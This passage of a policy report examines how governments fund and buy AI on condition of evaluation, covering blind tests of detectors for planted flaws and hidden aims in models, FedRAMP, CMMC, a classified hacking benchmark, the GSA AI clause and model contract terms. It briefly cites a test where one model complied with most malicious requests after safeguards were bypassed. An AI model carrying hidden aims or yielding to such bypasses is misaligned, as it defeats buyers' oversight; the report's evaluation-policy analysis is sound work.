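A team can also improve its odds by submitting many versions of its tool. If a team entered ten versions of a mediocre tool and their results were independent, at least one would pass Stage 1 about 67% of the time. Versions of one tool tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 10%. Most detectors also produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff for an alarm. A team that sets the cutoff after seeing the answers can pick one that happens to pass. To prevent both, each team should hand over one version with a fixed cutoff, and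 the tester should run it. Having the tester run it also prevents a team's engineers from inspecting the models by hand and crediting the tool with what they find.

Even with these rules, a tool that passes all three stages could miss flaws that arise by accident in training, because they may leave different traces from flaws that testers plant on purpose. The agency should tell buyers that the tool has only been shown to be good at detecting planted flaws.

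### Would targets crowd out basic research?

Critics can object that such a program funds what it can measure. A team trying to understand why models develop hidden aims has nothing to enter in a blind test after six months, and might switch to building detectors to get the money. In biomedicine, scientists with freer funding produced more high-impact papers, which supports this worry. The problem is more serious because the field is small. The Alignment Project's first round was worth about $36 million, more than a third of what Fist and colleagues estimate the whole field receives in a year. A funder of that size that insisted on numerical targets could change what most of the field works on.

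An agency can keep some of its money outside the gates for research that would fit badly into a pass-or-fail test. The Alignment Project already funds such work, including a study by economists of the rules and incentives around AI systems. Some basic research can also have a gate that requires no score. For example, ARIA's theory teams had to write a definition of a mathematical language that the software teams would then build. A fair test of that document is whether the programmers can use it.

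How much research to fund outside the gates is a matter of judgment. The worked example uses a problem where wrong answers are easy to recognize, but nobody yet knows how to build a blind test for a method meant to keep a much more capable future model honest. An agency that required such a test would end up with one that measures something else.

### Are there enough independent judges?

The other objection is that a small field can't supply independent reviewers. The people best able to assess a new safety method often work for a competing team, used to work with the applicants, or have a job at an AI company that funds the grants. The more than 800 groups that applied to the Alignment Project probably included many people who could have reviewed the proposals.

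Blind tests reduce the problem, because the tester needs to know how to build a flawed model and keep a secret but doesn't need an opinion on which theory is right. Statisticians and security firms can do much of that work. ARIA looked for attackers for its red team rather than people who write mathematical proofs, but it ruled out security firms with no real experience of such proofs, so the pool is still small. It also assigned one red team to several blue teams at once. If that red team misunderstands one kind of proof, it will repeat the mistake with every blue team. A second red team would cost £2 million to £3 million.

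An agency should therefore hire the tester before it chooses the teams. In the worked example, the tester gets about a fifth of the money, and its pay doesn't depend on which teams pass. If the agency can't find a competent, independent tester, the field isn't ready for a $4 million award, and the agency can spend the first year's money training testers instead.

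## Buying AI on condition of evaluation

A company that wants to sell AI to a government already has a product, so the agency can ask for evidence before it signs. US agencies have made purchases depend on outside assessments of computer security, through one program for cloud services and another for defense contractors. The Pentagon suspended the outside assessments for defense contractors in July 2026.

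### Outside assessors for cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011, applies to cloud services, meaning software or storage that customers use over the internet. A company that wants to sell a cloud service to the government normally hires an accredited assessor to test the service against a standard list of security controls. An agency official reads the assessor's report and decides whether to authorize the service. Other agencies can then reuse the same evidence, and the company must keep reporting on its security.

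FedRAMP authorization has often taken a year or more. GAO reported in 2024 that estimates of its cost ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. In 2025 the program began a redesign, called FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks.

Agencies that buy AI could also reuse one another's evidence, but only some of it. An encrypted file is equally safe at every agency, so one test of the encryption can serve them all. One test of whether a model helps hackers could too. But a model that summarizes scientific papers well may still misread disability claims, and only the agency that handles the claims can test for that.

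Under FedRAMP, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, so an assessor who fails too many clients may lose business. AI buyers should avoid this weakness.

### When contractors graded themselves

Many Pentagon contractors hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as engineering drawings. Their contracts oblige them to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, and for years the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general checked a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required safeguards such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

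A contractor's self-assessment can be badly wrong. In 2021 MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In 2022 an outside consultant put the score at −142. The company left the old score in the Pentagon's system for almost another year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

The gate formulas show why a contractor's own report of compliance is weak evidence. Suppose 60% of contractors comply. If all of them say they comply, and 70% of the others say the same, a contractor's statement raises the probability that it complies only from 60% to 68%. If an outside assessor passes 95% of the contractors that comply and 10% of those that don't, a pass raises the probability from 60% to 93%.

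The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to get this kind of outside check. It finalized the program's rules in October 2024, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The first phase still relied on self-assessments. From November 10, 2026, contractors with sensitive information would have needed an independent assessment to win a contract (Holland & Knight, 2026).

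On July 13 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending the second phase. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 companies needed an audit and roughly 100 assessors could give one. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said "the math just simply doesn't math." A certificate lasts three years, so each assessor would have had to finish about 333 audits a year, more than one every working day.

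Cost was the other reason. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses combined.

The 110 requirements still apply, but under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contracting officers must remove outside assessments of compliance from existing contracts and leave them out of new ones. They may still ask for self-assessments, and the government can do some evaluations itself.

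Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC at the Pentagon, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, also defended outside checks in its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI*, while supporting changes to cut costs and duplicate paperwork. Both have a stake in the program, as do the contractors who answered the Pentagon's request for comments. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses show that the audits were unpopular with the firms that had to pay for them, but they are little evidence of whether the audits worked.

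Davies argued, more convincingly, that CMMC relied too much on checks at a single point in time. A contractor can pass an audit in March and stop installing security updates in April. But a self-assessment has the same problem and a higher false pass rate. In its questions to industry, which the SBA Office of Advocacy published, the Pentagon asked whether firms self-assessed "only for compliance purposes." The Pentagon could have started with the few thousand contractors that hold the most sensitive data, since roughly 100 assessors could have audited them. In late October its task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

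AI buyers would face a different bottleneck. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, so testers would have few suppliers to examine, but each may release a new version every couple of months.

### A classified test before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It covers one kind of danger, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for developers that volunteer:

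1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model."
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
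5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The developer can then release the model whenever it chooses. The order doesn't say what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, and it states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. So the process has evidence, a criterion and an official who decides, but the official can't block a release. Its main benefit is that defenders of banks, hospitals and power companies can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model.

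An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The companies had a point about 90 days, because Anthropic published three system cards between April and July 2026, 63 and 45 days apart, and a 90-day review of one model would have run past the release of the next.

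The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the August 1 deadline. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether developers may also share models with foreign governments.

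Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) similarly describes the order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Nobody outside the government can confirm this while the framework is secret. The argument is strongest for companies that sell to federal agencies. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, a large customer whose requests a supplier may not want to refuse. TechTarget notes that it is unknown whether taking part will be voluntary in practice for companies bidding on government contracts.

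### CAISI's agreements

In August 2024, CAISI, the testing center at NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are for research and testing. They do not commit the government to buy anything, and a company can decline to sign one.

The executive order gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a supporting role, since the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, is one of the officials to be consulted. The order gives participating developers no advantage in bidding for contracts.

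Buyers can still use CAISI's results when it publishes them. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it used for comparison. An official choosing a chatbot could act on a gap that large without knowing much about AI. But the official would need results from the same tests for every bidder, and no purchasing rule requires CAISI to produce them.

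### One agency sets the standard and applies it

Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and determines which models reach it. Mingyan Liu objects to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The criteria for choosing trusted partners aren't public, so a utility that the government leaves out can't tell why.

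Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These nonprofits work for government sponsors, have secure buildings and already test software for the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

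The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified, but there are good reasons. A public test of hacking ability would give attackers a list of worthwhile targets and techniques. It would also become less useful over time, since developers could train on it, as they did on the public coding benchmarks. A foreign government could also use the threshold to learn which abilities worry the United States most.

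Those reasons justify withholding the questions and perhaps the threshold, but not the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies, how long a decision takes, how many models the NSA has examined and whether a developer can appeal. The Pentagon's testing office reports on weapons this way, with a classified version for those who need the details and a public one for everyone else.

Liu's proposal would remove the assessor's dependence on developers, which is FedRAMP's weak point, but the research centers depend on the government for nearly all their income. A center that relies on the Pentagon may hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark is poor. Having the centers report to someone besides the NSA, such as the congressional intelligence committees, would help. The simplest check would be to give a center some models with known hacking ability and see whether the NSA's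 benchmark ranks them correctly. The NSA could publish the result without revealing any of the questions.

### What the GSA clause requires

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. It published a draft contract clause for AI in March 2026 and a revised draft in June, and received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft departed from normal commercial practice. GSA issued the final clause as a deviation from its regulations, which let the clause take effect on October 19, before formal rulemaking.

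The clause is mainly about data. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product and runs its own data through the product. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. Where it applies, it overrides the supplier's usual terms of service.

Under the clause described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), companies that provide hosting or technical support may see government data only as far as the contract requires. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that show how the government works. For example, a log showing that an agency had asked 1,000 questions about one company might reveal an investigation.

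On reporting, the contractor must notify the government:

- within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause
- within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, makes it noticeably more biased, or lowers its performance or truthfulness

The seven-day rule partly solves the problem of products that change after an agency has approved them. But the contractor decides whether a change is material, and it can notify the government after the change has reached users. Many companies that sell to agencies build on another company's model and may not know what changed.

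The clause does not require a safety evaluation. The government "reserves the right" to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time. The clause sets no score that a model must reach, and an agency complies even if it runs no tests or ignores the results.

Some commenters worried about the open-ended list of things to test. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people and that an agency might use it as an excuse to reject a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political abuse than the earlier drafts. A right to test for anything, with no published pass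 mark, is a poor safeguard for either side, because it doesn't require an agency to test for dangers or stop an official from testing for political views.

### Purchasing memos and Pentagon rules

The White House budget office issued two memos on AI in April 2025. Under the one on purchasing, agencies should write terms for continued testing and monitoring into contracts and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. The one on use is stricter and requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output largely decides who gets a benefit, before they rely on it. They must also assess its likely effects, monitor it and stop using it if it doesn't meet the memo's minimum practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. This memo does not cover national security systems.

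This is the nearest thing to a gate in civilian purchasing, but the agency that wants the system also runs or arranges the test and can waive the rules. The memo sets no numerical standard, which makes sense for a rule covering everything from medical devices to benefit claims, so each agency has to write its own.

Will notes that a July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles." Federal rules on buying chatbots are therefore stricter on ideology than on safety.

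The Pentagon requires approval in stages for one kind of AI. Under the January 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that can choose and attack targets without further human action needs senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. Developers must show through realistic tests that it works against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again when its software changes. The directive exempts some weapons, such as those that defend a ship or base against sudden attack under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military needs. The second approval depends on good operational testing, which the cuts at DOT&E have made harder to get.

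Most of the AI that the Pentagon buys does not choose targets, so those reviews don't apply. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release and to make a supplier's ability to do this a primary purchasing criterion. Thirty days is enough for a good evaluation only if the department has written the test and hired the tester before the model comes out.

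### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess software before using it to make or support decisions about people. The department fills in a questionnaire about the system, the data and the possible harm, and the score puts the system in one of four levels. Systems at higher levels need review by outside experts, more human involvement and approval from more senior officials. The department must publish the results and update them when the system changes. These rules apply whether it builds or buys the system.

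The levels put less burden on low-risk purchases, so a department that buys software to sort routine forms faces far fewer steps than one that buys software to assess asylum claims. But the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself, much as Pentagon contractors grade their own security. The score also measures only how much harm a bad decision could do, so it can guide how rigorously to test the system but can't replace the test.

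### Six terms for a contract

These rules show what an evaluation contract needs, though none gives an agency a complete one. Suppose a benefits office plans to spend $4 million over two years on an AI assistant that reads disability claims and drafts letters. It would begin with a $300,000 pilot and keep an option to buy the rest.

| Term | What the example contract states |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, its safeguards, its instructions and the tools it can use |
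| Tester | A firm that the office hires and pays, and that has done no work for the supplier in the past two years |
| Threshold | At most one session in 47,000 in which the assistant reveals another person's records, and at most 40 wrong summaries in 2,000 real claims that staff have already decided |
| Retest trigger | A short test for every new version or change in safeguards, and the full test every six months |
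| Remedy | The supplier keeps the tested version running until a new one passes; the office pays nothing while the service is suspended and can end the contract after two failed tests |
| Publication | The version, tester, date, scores and any waiver, within 30 days |

The office needs the first term because a score applies only to the version tested. It needs the second because a supplier that picks its own tester or grades itself can get the result it wants, as FedRAMP and CMMC show.

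The threshold has to stop bad suppliers without often failing good ones. The office wants to be 95% sure that the assistant leaks a record in fewer than one session in 10,000. If it requires 30,000 sessions without a leak, an assistant ten times safer than required, with one leak in 100,000 sessions, would fail 26% of the time by chance. If it requires 47,000 sessions with at most one leak, the evidence is just as strong, and the same assistant would fail only 8% of the time. At $1 a session, the longer test costs $17,000 more. In the test of 2,000 claims, an assistant that gets 1.5% wrong passes about 97% of the time, while one that gets 3% wrong passes less than 1% of the time.

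A full test for every update would delay improvements, so the contract requires a shorter one of 1,500 sessions. If an update raises the rate of leaks to one in 500, this test shows at least one leak 95% of the time. If the rate is still one in 100,000, it gives a false alarm about 1.5% of the time. It would catch a smaller increase, to one in 5,000, only 26% of the time, so the contract also requires a full test every six months.

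Governments usually have trouble with the remedy. GSA has a broad right to suspend a model at any time, but an office that has reassigned its claims staff can't use that right without making claimants wait. The supplier therefore has to keep the tested version available, and the office should keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims by hand. Banning the supplier would usually be the wrong response. The Pentagon can exclude a company from sensitive systems over supply chain risk, but the rules define that as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and a poor test score doesn't meet that definition. Officials must also first find that milder measures aren't available.

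Publishing the score lets other agencies reuse it and lets outsiders see when an office waives its own threshold. The supplier would want to keep some details private, and the tester has to keep the test sessions secret, but neither needs the score to be secret. If MORSECORP's customers and competitors had seen its reported score of 104, someone might have questioned it sooner.

### Who pays when the supplier is small

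A fixed testing cost falls hardest on small contracts. The full privacy test in the example costs $47,000, which is about 1% of a $4 million contract but 24% of a $200,000 one. A CMMC certification costing $593,800 would take nearly three years of profit from a firm that sells the Pentagon $2 million of parts a year at a 10% profit margin. Such a firm might reasonably stop selling to the Pentagon, which would then lose a supplier that hadn't failed any test.

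In the example the office pays the tester, so a small bidder doesn't have to raise the money. Paying also gives officials a reason to keep the test no longer than necessary. The office can reduce the cost further by testing only its two or three best bidders and by setting a lighter test, with fewer than 47,000 sessions, for products that can do little harm, such as a tool that suggests meeting times.

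Small companies also rely on large ones. A ten-person firm that builds a claims assistant on a model from OpenAI or Google can't make either company report changes to its model, but the GSA clause requires the firm to notify the government of them. The final clause is narrower than the June draft in that it extends its requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data. But it holds the contractor to "best efforts" in vetting AI subcontractors, a stricter duty than the draft's "due diligence," according to Will. GSA could help small firms by collecting change notices directly from the few companies that make the underlying models and passing them to every contractor that builds on those models.

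### When there are few suppliers

A threat to stop buying works only if the government can do without the supplier and the supplier cares about the sale. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to federal agencies for $1 for a year, and withholding $1 puts little pressure on a company. If an agency terminates an order for cause, the GSA clause limits what the contractor owes for removing its system to 25% of that order, or 25 cents on a $1 order. The companies presumably wanted users, publicity and later contracts, so an agency that accepts a promotional price should make renewal at the full price conditional on the test.

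The government gave up a major supplier in early 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) refers to the "very public breakup" between the government and Anthropic that preceded GSA's first draft of the clause. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government could end the relationship because other companies sold comparable models. But it used its leverage to remove a supplier's restrictions, when it could have used the same leverage to obtain test results.

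An agency has more influence over its suppliers if it buys from at least two and writes its software so that it can switch between their models. It can then run the same test on each model and move work to one that passes. This costs more than a single contract, partly because staff have to check that their instructions work on each model. The models may also share a fault, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Switching won't help then, and the agency has to keep people on the task until one of the models improves.
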